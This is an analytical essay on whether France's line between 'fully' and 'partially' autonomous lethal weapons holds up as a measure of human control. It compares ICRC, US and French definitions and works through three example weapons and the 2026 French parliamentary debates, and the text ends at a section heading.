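# Fully and partially autonomous weapons: is the distinction coherent for human control?

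## What do full autonomy, partial autonomy and human control mean for a weapon?

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Some definitions include landmines and the radar-guided guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles. Better sensors and machine learning have since widened the range of targets such weapons can attack and the places where they can work. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since the mid-2010s, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). France and several other states renounce "fully" autonomous lethal weapons but allow "partially" autonomous ones, which they say remain under human control. Whether that distinction is coherent depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and people in the field use them in several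 incompatible ways.

### The steps of an attack, and where the person stands

In any attack, someone or something has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target and strike it. These steps are a weapon's critical functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses the phrase slightly more narrowly, to mean selecting and attacking targets (ICRC, 2021). A machine can also steer, navigate or keep a camera pointed at a moving object without human help, but few people think a missile raises a moral problem because it corrects its own course.

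A weapon is remote-controlled when an operator elsewhere steers and fires it. It is automated when it runs through a fixed sequence that someone has started, as a missile does when it flies to coordinates its crew entered. An autonomous system also runs without a person, but its next action depends on its surroundings. ICRC (2019) described such systems as operating "based on interaction with their environment". The border between automated and autonomous is blurry, because even a landmine triggered by a simple pressure plate reacts to its surroundings. The labels also fit functions better than whole machines, since a drone may navigate autonomously but carry a missile that only a pilot can fire.

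A person's role is usually described by their place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a person in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves that particular attack. With a person on the loop, it fires unless a supervisor stops it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene during the attack. These terms describe whether a person can intervene, but not how well they use that power. An operator may approve the system's recommendations without checking them, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

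### Two ways of defining an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definitions are functional, meaning that they depend on which tasks the machine does without a person, whatever its technology. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, a radar signal) match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose, and will probably not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where, and this lack of knowledge is central to the definition. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and the ICRC includes mines, some ship-defence guns and some loitering munitions. It excludes weapons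 that only navigate alone or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. The ICRC also objects to describing weapons as "deciding" anything, because a human always decides to launch them, so "select" is best read as meaning that the sensor readings match the profile.

The US definition is close to this. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. "Operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override, belong to this class too. The directive does not cover mines. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates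 semi-autonomous weapons with having a person in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a person on the loop.

The first American definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, and the second on what its users *intend*. Anduril, a US arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security recounts that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. As the definitions are written, a drone like that fits both classes. The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

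The rival approach defines autonomy by degree and reserves the word "autonomous" for machines with unusually advanced capabilities. In 2017, for example, Britain's defence ministry described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the wording. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and may also be able to change the rules for doing so.

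In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) criticize both approaches. They find the functional definition too broad because it groups decades-old missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines with the newest armed drones, which pose different problems. They object to the demanding definitions on political and legal grounds. Politically, a state can set the bar so high that none of its own weapons meet it, and then renounce the class without giving anything up. Legally, a weapon that can rewrite its own rules after launch could not pass the required legal tests for new weapons, so if this ability is part of the definition, autonomous weapons are unlawful before anyone has argued the question. The legal objection is weaker when the definition is meant to mark out a forbidden class, because the drafter then wants the weapons it covers to be unlawful, but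 the political objection is stronger.

The term "fully autonomous" defines a weapon by its degree of autonomy, which has no agreed measure. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that no universally accepted standard exists for calling a weapon fully autonomous, and that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. A line can still be drawn on a spectrum, as with speed limits, but those work because a driver and a police officer can read the same number. France draws its line by whether a weapon can set or change its own mission and use lethal force outside human control. A weapon that the ICRC simply calls autonomous can therefore be only "partially" autonomous in French usage, and many disagreements about the subject start from that difference.

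The meaning of "human control" is no more settled. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the UN experts now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues report. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarised in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, sorted the means of control into three kinds. People can limit the weapon itself, for instance to one type of target or a short running time. They can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and step in. Much of the dispute over partial autonomy is about whether limits that a commander sets before launch can replace a person watching when the weapon strikes. *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages is no substitute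 for control in use.

### The rules of war that a user must satisfy

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
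- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
- **Legal review:** under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

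The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this legal review, which determines whether a weapon could be used lawfully, from the approval by senior officials that Directive 3000.09 requires for many autonomous weapons. A weapon can pass the legal review and still be refused approval on policy grounds.

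All these rules bind people, so the ICRC concludes that someone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge every strike that could follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes in that time. Someone who fires at a chosen target has only one strike to judge, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which strike will follow. Judging every possible strike may be manageable over open sea for ten minutes, but it looks close to impossible over a town for a day, which is why limits of place and time matter so much in these debates.

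### Three weapons to test the line on

**Case A: a ship-defence gun in automatic mode.** Phalanx is a fast-firing American gun with its own radars. Warships carry it as a last defence against missiles and aircraft.

1. The crew switches the gun to automatic, usually because they expect an attack.
2. The search radar sweeps the sky and the sea surface, and a computer checks each object's speed and course against preset criteria for a threat.
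3. When an object meets the criteria, a second radar tracks it, and the gun turns and fires with no further order.
4. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing shells, and the system corrects its aim until the threat is gone. Then it goes back to searching.

An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so its last two kilometres take less than seven seconds. This is why a ship's defensive weapon has an automatic mode. The crew is "on the loop" because it can stop the weapon from firing. The weapon is autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The US Department of Defense also classes it as autonomous, but as operator-supervised, and exempts such weapons from senior approval when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and engage only equipment, not people.

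**Case B** is a loitering munition sent to attack one class of vehicle. This is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and dives into it.

1. A commander fixes the mission framework: the class of target (say, one model of tank), the area, the time window and the conditions for attack.
2. The crew loads these limits and launches the munition, which flies to the area and circles.
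3. Its sensors scan the ground, and software compares what they pick up with a stored profile of the vehicle.
4. On a match, the munition dives and explodes. If it finds no match before time runs out, it flies home, ditches or destroys itself, depending on the design.

Nobody approves the particular tank, and in the version most important to the argument, there is no radio link to call the munition back. Weapons close to this description exist. Israel's Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia had used the V2U, a munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. A UN panel on Libya, quoted by the British advocacy group Article 36, described drones in the 2020 fighting as programmed to attack without a data link, in effect a "fire, forget and find" capability. The panel named the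 Turkish Kargu-2, but its maker disputes that the drone worked this way.

The American classification of case B depends on how the commander words the order. A munition sent after a model of tank is autonomous, because a model is not a "specific target group". The same munition, with much the same software, is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a column that a scout has just seen, because a particular formation is such a group. In a variation from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

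**Case C: a crewed strike on a target that software proposed.** The weapon here may be an ordinary guided bomb.

1. Drones, satellites and intercepted communications feed data into a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets but releases no weapon.
2. The software flags a building or vehicle as a probable military target and puts it on a list.
3. An analyst checks the entry, and a commander approves the strike.
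4. An aircrew receives the coordinates, flies there and drops the bomb, which guides itself to the point they were given.

A person is in the loop at every formal stage, and the functional definitions do not class the arrangement as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC excludes decision-support tools from its definition. The Department of Defense treats a system as semi-autonomous when it only cues potential targets to an operator, provided that the operator actually controls the selection. But the software finds and first identifies the target, and the people at later stages may know little about the place beyond what the software shows them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this software chain should itself count as a weapon system.

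### What "coherent" will mean

A line between full and partial autonomy is coherent if it passes three tests. The first is that it can be defined without contradiction, which means that no weapon meets both definitions and neither definition requires something it also rules out. The Altius shows how easily two definitions that seem reasonable can overlap.

The distinction must also classify real weapons consistently. Two competent officers with the same facts about the munition in case B should put it in the same class, and that class should not change because an enemy jams its radio or somebody rewords the order. A new label is appropriate if an army rebuilds a weapon or takes away its operator. The problem is a label that changes when nothing about the weapon or its use has changed, or that stays the same when something has.

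Finally, the line must correspond to human control, since that is what its defenders say it protects. Weapons on the permitted side should generally leave people with more control over who and what they strike than weapons on the forbidden side would. A ban on all weapons heavier than 100 kilograms would be consistent and stable, but it would have nothing to do with control. To meet this requirement, the line must give a defensible account of case B, where a commander sets tight limits but nobody sees the target, and case C, where several people approve the target but perhaps none of them examines it.

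## Where does France draw the line?

France separates weapons that cannot leave the limits a commander has set from weapons that could rewrite those limits themselves. This distinction does not depend on whether a person approves each attack, a question the main French texts mostly leave to commanders. The slogans make this easy to miss, and in 2026 two French parliamentary reports gave opposite interpretations of the doctrine on this point.

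### From a slogan to a definition, 2019–2020

Florence Parly, then minister for the armed forces, announced France's policy on 5 April 2019 in a speech at Saclay, near Paris. She firmly refused to hand decisions over life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. The English version of the French Ministry of Defence's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), written by the ministry's ethics committee, gives her best-known line as "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day." Her refusal covered only machines at the far end of the scale of autonomy.

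In August 2019 French diplomats brought something closer to a definition to the CCW talks in Geneva. They asked other states not to confuse lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) with existing weapons that are merely remote-controlled or automated, or that use AI to help people decide. France counted only fully autonomous systems as LAWS, and a weapon had to meet two conditions to qualify. It had to be able to define or alter the framework of its own mission without human validation, and to use lethal force "without any form of human control or oversight". The loitering munition in case B cannot change the class of target, the area or the time window that its crew entered, so it does not meet the first condition and was not a LAWS in the French sense.

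The armed forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE, had a similar scale with four grades. Crews operate systems in the lowest grade remotely, as they do the Reaper drone. A "supervised" system handles basic tasks such as navigation and aiming while an operator watches constantly and chooses the higher tasks. A "semi-autonomous" system also carries out the higher tasks, which include designating and engaging targets. People still write its programming and rules of engagement and limit each mission in space and time, and only they can change any of this. A "fully autonomous" system, the highest grade, can modify its own programming and is not subordinate to the chain of command, so nobody can control it or switch it off. The French "semi-autonomous" grade is therefore broader than the American one, which requires an operator to have selected the targets.

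A parliamentary fact-finding mission took a broader view of LAWS in July 2020. Its rapporteurs, the deputies Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, observed that campaigners tend to favour broad definitions, while major military powers, including France, tend to favour narrow ones. They defined LAWS as weapons "capable of choosing and engaging a target on their own without human intervention" in a changing environment. This definition does not depend on who sets the weapon's mission. Read literally, it covers case B and arguably a ship-defence gun in automatic mode. Yet the deputies also reported that no LAWS existed, so they must have understood "choosing" or "a changing environment" in a more demanding way. If the ministry had taken their wording literally and kept Parly's promise, France would have had to give up weapons that its armed forces want.

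### What the ethics committee refused and what it allowed

In January 2020, Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion, which it delivered on 29 April 2021. The committee's 18 members included retired generals, lawyers, engineers and academics. The opinion is only advisory, but in a report for the National Assembly, *En faveur d'un traité juridiquement contraignant*, Pribetich (2026) describes it as the basis of current French doctrine.

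The committee took its idea of autonomy from robotics, where an autonomous object computes and carries out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of any other agent but within specifications that people have written. The committee then sorted lethal weapons with this kind of autonomy into two classes.

The forbidden class is the fully autonomous lethal weapon system (SALA in French, LAWS in the English version). Its programming lets it change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework for its use. It can also compute decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by human commanders. The committee used "assessment" to mean the reasoning in which a commander considers everything that bears on the military situation and decides what to do.

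France permits partially autonomous lethal weapon systems. Commanders who have assessed the situation may, on their own responsibility, assign these systems tasks in critical functions "such as identification, classification, interception and engagement", within limits of space and time and under certain conditions. The systems must also have technical safeguards or design features that prevent failures and misuse and keep commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report. The French name, SALIA, stands for lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy". The word "partially" comes from the English version and makes the systems sound more limited than they are.

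"Engagement" means the attack itself, so commanders may let the machine carry out the whole sequence from identifying an object to striking it. In case B, a French commander could judge that a certain valley holds enemy armour and no civilians, limit the munition to one model of tank, an area of ten square kilometres and a period of forty minutes, and launch it. The munition would then find, classify and hit a tank that nobody on the French side had seen. It would still be in the permitted class as long as it could not change those limits and had adequate safeguards.

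The committee's questions for legal reviewers include whether a system should be able to open fire without human intervention and, if so, whether on people or on equipment. It left both parts open. It also accepted that human control may consist "of supervising high-level goals rather than directly monitoring the weapon system's combat actions". It called for a risk analysis that includes ethical principles to address whether commanders may legitimately assign targeting and opening fire to a machine at all.

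The committee paid less attention to the other two cases. It mentioned Phalanx, the gun in case A, and worried about who would be responsible if it shot down a harmless aircraft. It also listed the self-protection of ships as an advantage of partial autonomy. Case C falls outside the scheme because the committee excluded decision-support software, which it considered not lethal in itself. It acknowledged that such software raises ethical questions but left them for later.

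Its four reasons for refusing full autonomy help to explain why the line runs where it does:

1. A fully autonomous weapon would break the chain of command.
2. It would contradict a principle of the French constitution, that the country's political authorities must have "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces".
3. It would give no assurance of compliance with international humanitarian law.
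4. It would go against military ethics and the commitments of French soldiers to honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. The committee feared an "identity crisis" in the ranks.

Only the legal reason is mainly about the people such a weapon might wrongly kill. The first two are about obedience, and the ethical one is largely about what soldiers owe to themselves and their profession. If the main worry is that commanders will lose control of a weapon, then a munition that kills within its orders is tolerable even when nobody saw the target, and one that changes its orders is intolerable even if it hits only tanks. Many opponents of autonomous weapons focus instead on the strike itself and whether a person judged that particular target to be lawful, so the two groups can mean quite different things by "human control".

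The committee wanted the refusal to also cover making and exporting fully autonomous weapons. It left out research, partly because French forces may one day have to defend themselves against an enemy that uses such weapons.

### The conditions for partial autonomy

The committee expected partially autonomous weapons to bring benefits in speed, precision and the protection of soldiers, among other things. In return it demanded five guarantees, which it called the "5 Cs":

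- command, meaning that the chain of responsibility, command and internal control stays in place
- risk control, through risk analysis, technical and operational validation, and systematic feedback from use
- compliance, with legal checks throughout the weapon's life
- competence, through the training of soldiers and the education of the authorities above them
- confidence, which requires testing and qualifying the critical automated functions, keeping control of hardware and software, and writing down who is responsible for what

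A careful ministry would want most of these for any complicated weapon. The committee separates the two classes in its fifth principle (P5) and a few of its 25 guidelines.

According to P5, the classes differ in "nature", by which the committee meant the human involvement in certain critical functions. It added that the distinction "cannot hinge solely on proper human use of the system" and must also rest on technical and organisational safeguards. This is because, in exceptional cases, overriding a weapon's specifications could bring an operational advantage that commanders would find acceptable. A crew's promise not to use a dangerous ability is therefore not enough, though a certified lock on it might be. This makes the French scheme stricter in form than the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what users intend.

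The guidelines turn this into instructions:

- **G5:** Commanders must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action by the weapon. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, or cancel it.
- **G6:** Commanders must define a framework for each mission: the target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without one, and must never be able to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes.
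- **G7:** In an emergency, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework.
- **G8:** One partially autonomous weapon must not be able to give another a mission outside the original framework without prior validation.
- **G9:** The ministry should clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may go on learning during a mission. The committee's own preference was to keep machine learning for use offline, between missions.
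- **G17:** There must be mechanisms to keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary".

Where France draws the line depends almost entirely on the framework in G6, and the committee set no maximum area or duration for it. The definition of partial autonomy would allow a framework of ten square kilometres for forty minutes or one of a province for a week. Other rules, including the law of war and the requirement to assess the situation first, would probably stop a commander from choosing the larger one.

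The words "if necessary" in G17 matter for case B, where nobody can call the munition back. The French Ministry of Defence's ethics committee listed several ways for people to take back control, including constant communication, an abort device and self-destruction when contact is lost, and treated a kill switch as one option among many. The joint doctrine centre expects mobile semi-autonomous systems to have a link through which commanders can modify or halt the mission. These systems may deliberately stop communicating for stealth. If they lose contact by accident, they must keep strictly to the last framework they received, which may require them to return or stand by. The opinion's appendix suggests a separate level just below full autonomy, "semi-autonomous" without any communication links, for weapons that the ICRC would call autonomous. Case B would belong at this level, close to the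 limit of what France permits but within it.

### Why "appropriate" control and not "meaningful" control

France presented the distinction in Geneva as a "two-tier approach" in a 2021 paper, and again in a 2024 paper with European partners. Under this approach, states would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France also used the phrase "appropriate human control", while others in the talks more often ask for "meaningful" control. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) briefly explain in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French Senate, that France considers "appropriate" the more practical standard for military operations.

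The ethics committee developed the idea further on 14 January 2025 in its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, an opinion on military AI in general. Under principle 8, human decision in the use of AI-equipped systems depends on context, including whether the environment is hostile or permissive. It must also remain subordinate to the assessment of the situation, for which commanders at every level are responsible. Because the criteria for accepting automation therefore vary with circumstances, recommendation 6 is that the technology should, where needed, let commanders and their delegates raise or lower the automation of certain functions.

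Suppose an air-defence system has such a setting. Near a civilian airport in quiet times, its commander might require a person to approve every shot. During a mass drone attack on a base, the same commander might let it fire without approval. France would call the weapon partially autonomous in both cases, because the label is based on the most that commanders may assign to the machine. Knowing the label therefore helps little in judging how much control anyone exercised over a given shot. The committee did add some checks. For instance, whoever takes the decision must report it to a higher authority, and training should help soldiers notice when an AI function has degraded and they need to take over.

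Constance Le Grip, a deputy in President Macron's party, gave the best explanation of "appropriate" in June 2026, when the National Assembly debated a resolution on autonomous weapons. Pribetich, who drafted the resolution, wanted it to refer to "effective" human control. Le Grip moved to replace the word because, to her, it implied that a person must intervene directly and continuously throughout the mission. In her account, "appropriate" control varies in degree and timing with the system, the mission and the context. It also includes work done beforehand, such as checking data, evaluating the system and limiting where and when it can operate, and stronger control at that stage allows more autonomy later.

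Pribetich replied that control is effective when it is real and not symbolic. He said the person must understand the system and its limits well enough, be able to monitor results and detect errors, have the time and means to intervene, and have the power to change, ignore or stop what the system does. He thought "appropriate" control would drop some of these conditions. He also cited the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of some high-risk systems, although it does not cover military systems. The Assembly's European affairs committee agreed with him and rejected the amendment.

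Pribetich asked that a person be *able* to step in, not that anyone intervene continuously, so the two were partly arguing about different things. They do disagree about whether precautions before launch can make up for being unable to step in afterwards, and the answer determines whether the munition in case B is acceptable. It is acceptable under "appropriate" control if its limits are tight enough, but never under "effective" control as Pribetich defined it, because nobody can stop it. The "appropriate" standard sets no minimum and lets the state that uses the weapon decide what is appropriate. The "effective" standard, applied strictly, would rule out ordinary missiles that nobody can recall, unless choosing the target beforehand counts as control, which would mean accepting part of Le Grip's argument.

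### Two parliamentary readings from 2026

The same disagreement appears in the two parliamentary reports of that summer. In report no. 2939, of 17 June, Pribetich cited the 2021 opinion and wrote that French doctrine can accept partially autonomous weapons if they work within a strictly defined framework, in situations foreseen in advance, and if humans keep the final decision to engage. Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, went further in the European affairs committee's debate and said that under French doctrine no weapon system in the French armed forces works without a human "in the loop".

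In Senate report no. 861, of 7 July, Le Gleut and colleagues give a different account. They describe the operator of a partially autonomous weapon as "on the loop", with no need to intervene in each decision, and no longer necessarily "in the loop", approving each use of force.

The senators are closer to the doctrine on this point. The 2021 definition lists engagement among the functions that commanders may assign to the machine, and it does not reserve the final decision for a person. Pribetich's version can be reconciled with the definition if "the final decision to engage" means the decision to launch. But a person decides to launch every weapon, so the condition would then exclude almost nothing. That reading also fits poorly with the rest of his report, where he worries about systems that select and engage a target without human assessment "at the relevant moment".

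The senators are inconsistent about what being "on the loop" requires. In their summary, the operator only has to define in advance the conditions under which the weapon may act. In the body of the report, the operator also supervises the weapon and can interrupt it, which is the usual meaning of the phrase. Their main example of partially autonomous weapons that already exist, "fire-and-forget" missiles, meets only the first description, because nobody can redirect these missiles after launch. In the usual vocabulary, a person who can no longer intervene is out of the loop. If the summary is right, "on the loop" covers any weapon whose user defined in advance when it may act, including the munition in case B.

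Pribetich also used a missile as his example, telling the committee that a guided missile is a partially autonomous weapon because it steers towards its target while remaining under human control. But a person normally picks the target of such a missile before firing, so even the ICRC would not count it as autonomous. Neither example shows what French doctrine allows when the weapon itself finds the target.

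Each reading suits the wider argument it appears in. Pribetich wanted France to lead the push for a binding treaty, and a strict national doctrine would help that campaign. The senators warned that France is unprepared for robotic warfare. They recommended developing increasingly autonomous systems for defence without adding new rules that would slow the country down, and they wanted no field of research closed for defensive purposes. They also suggested that "lethality" loses its meaning when autonomous systems fight one another. That is fair for an interceptor that hunts small drones over open country, but much less so for a robot that attacks vehicles, because someone may be inside.

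### The resolution, and the state of the doctrine

The resolution that the European affairs committee adopted on 17 June does not choose between the readings. Its preamble starts from the Geneva expert group's broad definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. It then exempts systems "integrating autonomy functions under human control", the SALIA, whose regulated use remains possible under the ethics committee's distinction. Le Grip proposed the exemption because the broad wording could otherwise have covered missile defences and targeting aids that French forces use or are developing. Pribetich supported it. The committee rejected another Le Grip amendment, which would have written the distinction into the operative part, which contains the resolution's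 demands.

This settles little, as Case B shows. The munition fits the broad definition and is exempt only if it counts as being under human control. The preamble also commits France to "effective" human control over every decision to use lethal force, so supporters of either reading can quote the text.

Resolutions of this kind express the Assembly's view and do not bind the government. This one went on to the foreign affairs committee, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale. In July the committee accepted two amendments from the resolution's sponsor, neither of which concerns who decides on an attack. Pribetich's *Amendement N° AE20* (2026) narrowed the title to *lethal* autonomous weapons, to exclude non-lethal or support equipment. Pribetich's *Amendement N° AE18* (2026) updated a reference to the Geneva group's draft text from the May 2025 version to that of 5 June 2026.

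The version of 17 June ends with a request for a "public and transparent" clarification of France's position on autonomy in lethal weapons. The senators called for an update of the doctrine. Participants in both inquiries still relied on the ethics committee's opinions of 2021 and 2025, which suggests the ministry had not published a replacement by July 2026.

Le Gleut and colleagues report, however, that the army's Future Combat Command is writing new doctrine at the tactical level, for the trials of Pendragon, an experimental unit of about twenty air and ground robots that France plans to have by 2027. Pendragon's software is supposed to direct the robots by tactical reasoning that it re-evaluates in real time. Guideline G6 allows such a unit to revise its plan any number of times but not to leave its mission framework, so the officers writing the doctrine will have to work out which revisions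 would take it outside that framework.

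## Is the French definition consistent, and does any weapon fall on its forbidden side?

French texts use three conditions to define a "fully" autonomous weapon. The supervision condition is that the weapon uses lethal force while nobody oversees it. The command condition is that it answers to no chain of command, so nobody can give it orders or switch it off. The framework condition is that it can set its own aims, or change its mission framework, without a person's approval.

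Authors combine these conditions differently. In Geneva in 2019, French diplomats joined the framework and supervision conditions with an "and". The joint doctrine centre (CICDE) combined the framework and command conditions. Le Gleut and colleagues list all three in their Senate report. Pribetich, writing for the National Assembly about three weeks before them, used an "or". He summarised the doctrine as France refusing to hand the lethal decision to a system that can alter its framework on its own or act without human validation, so either ability is enough for France to refuse.

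### All of the conditions, or any one of them

If a weapon must meet every condition to be forbidden, the forbidden weapon is unsupervised, outside command and able to rewrite its mission. It is hard to think of an army that would order one, so a state gives up nothing by renouncing it. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who sat on the ethics committee and defended its work, also writes in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that no one wants full autonomy, because a weapon that set its own rules would be unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless".

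If meeting one condition is enough to forbid a weapon, France would have to renounce a kind of missile already in service, because the fire-and-forget missiles that Le Gleut and colleagues cite meet the supervision condition from launch.

It is reasonable to say that the crew controlled the missile by choosing its target. But this counts an action taken before launch as control, and the commander in case B also set limits before launch. The 2019 text requires the absence of any human control, and launching a weapon within set limits is surely some form of control. If so, almost no weapon that a person launches on purpose meets the supervision condition, and the condition no longer distinguishes between such weapons.

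| Weapon | Unsupervised? | Outside command? | Can alter its framework? | Forbidden if all must hold? | Forbidden if one is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ship-defence gun in automatic mode | No, the crew can stop it | No | No | No | No |
| B: loitering munition with no radio link | Yes, after launch | Arguably, after launch | No | No | Yes |
| C: crewed strike on a target that software proposed | Only once the bomb is falling | No | No | No | No, unless the falling bomb counts as autonomous |
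| Fire-and-forget missile | Yes, after launch | Arguably, after launch | No | No | Yes |

The way to resolve this dilemma is to let the framework condition alone determine which weapons are forbidden. A weapon that can rewrite its orders is to that extent already outside command, so the command condition adds little. This reading permits the missile and case B, and it does not make the forbidden class empty by definition. It also fits the French Ministry of Defence's opinion best, because the ethics committee repeatedly stressed that a permitted weapon cannot change the scope of its own action. The drawback is that the ban then has no bearing on whether anybody watches an attack.

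The committee's wording needs some repair before it can support this reading. It defines forbidden weapons as capable of both changing their rules beyond their framework and acting without any assessment of the situation by commanders. Suppose a commander carefully studies a valley, then launches a munition that can widen its own search area. The munition acts after an assessment, so it may fall outside the forbidden class. But it isn't a proper member of the permitted class either, because guideline G6 denies partially autonomous weapons any capacity to leave their framework. A munition with fixed limits but poor safeguards also belongs to neither class. The first munition would be forbidden if "capable" covered any weapon that could be launched without an assessment. But a careless officer could launch almost any autonomous weapon that way, so the assessment condition would be true of nearly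 all of them, and again only the framework condition would separate the two classes.

These gaps are a less serious fault than a contradiction would be, and no weapon clearly meets both definitions. The committee could close the gaps by refusing every autonomous lethal weapon that fails the permitted definition, but the forbidden class would then be much larger than the one France has described in Geneva.

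### Difficulties inside the opinion

The framework condition also has a logical problem. Under the CICDE's definition, a fully autonomous system can modify its own programming. According to a footnote in the French Ministry of Defence's opinion, certain experts regard this as an oxymoron. They argue that a person would have to give the machine that ability, so the modification would itself be programmed. Taken strictly, their objection means that no machine could belong to the forbidden class, since a machine only ever does what its program allows.

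The committee's own summary contains an answer when it notes that people write a system's rules, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". Suppose a programmer programs a munition to widen its search if it finds nothing, and a commander then sets a search area of ten square kilometres. If the munition searches fifteen, it has followed its program but exceeded the commander's limit. If the commander knew of the instruction and accepted fifteen as the outer limit, the munition has stayed within the commander's limits. The definition therefore makes sense if it refers to the commander's limits and not to the program, and the test for any weapon is whether a commander approved the outermost limits it can reach.

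This affects the committee's claim that forbidden weapons "do not yet exist", which referred to the systems described by the CICDE and by French diplomats. The committee thought that others might build such machines in the medium term, including terrorist groups and countries that do not share French values. Pribetich was less sure in 2026, writing that fully autonomous systems in the strict sense remain limited and that people still debate whether any are operational. Five years of engineering may explain part of the difference, but how the weapons are defined probably explains more. A machine that nobody can command or switch off would be something new, but a munition that widens its search without the commander's approval could have been built with the technology of 2021.

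The committee's treatment of Phalanx, the gun in case A, is mostly consistent with its definitions. It discussed the gun under the risks of partially autonomous weapons, even though it wrote that the gun detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention. The definitions allow this because the gun cannot leave its framework. But Phalanx does contradict principle P5's explanation that the classes differ because of human involvement in certain critical functions. Commanders may assign every step from identification to engagement to a permitted weapon, leaving no human involved in any of them during the attack. A 2021 summary, *French Defense Ethics Committee’s Opinion*, quotes a stronger version of the claim, in which "the human remains at the heart of decisions on the use of lethal force". For a gun in automatic mode, this can only refer to the people who switch it on and could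 switch it off.

The lower boundary of the permitted class is less consistent. The committee excluded simple automated devices, such as a naval mine that detects a warship and explodes. Jeangène Vilmer groups "some air defense systems" with mines because they always react the same way to the same stimulus, and he calls a system autonomous only if it can learn and adjust. By his test, Phalanx is probably just automated because its criteria are preset, although the opinion he helped write discusses it as partially autonomous. His own examples of partially autonomous weapons, which include two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, also fit his test poorly. A munition that compares objects with a fixed profile, as in case B, doesn't learn either. Where this boundary falls doesn't affect the ban, but it determines whether the committee's 25 guidelines apply to a weapon.

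The most troublesome passage is paragraph 55 of the opinion, where the committee concedes that commanders may, in exceptional cases, find it acceptable to override a weapon's specifications. This is harmless if it means that a commander may issue new limits, which guideline G7 already provides for. But if it means that a commander may accept a weapon that exceeds its limits by itself, then the refusal of full autonomy has an exception, even though principle P3 calls the use of such weapons "absolutely contrary" to constitutional principle. The committee responded to the temptation to override specifications with safeguards, but did not say that commanders must resist it.

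### Learning during a mission

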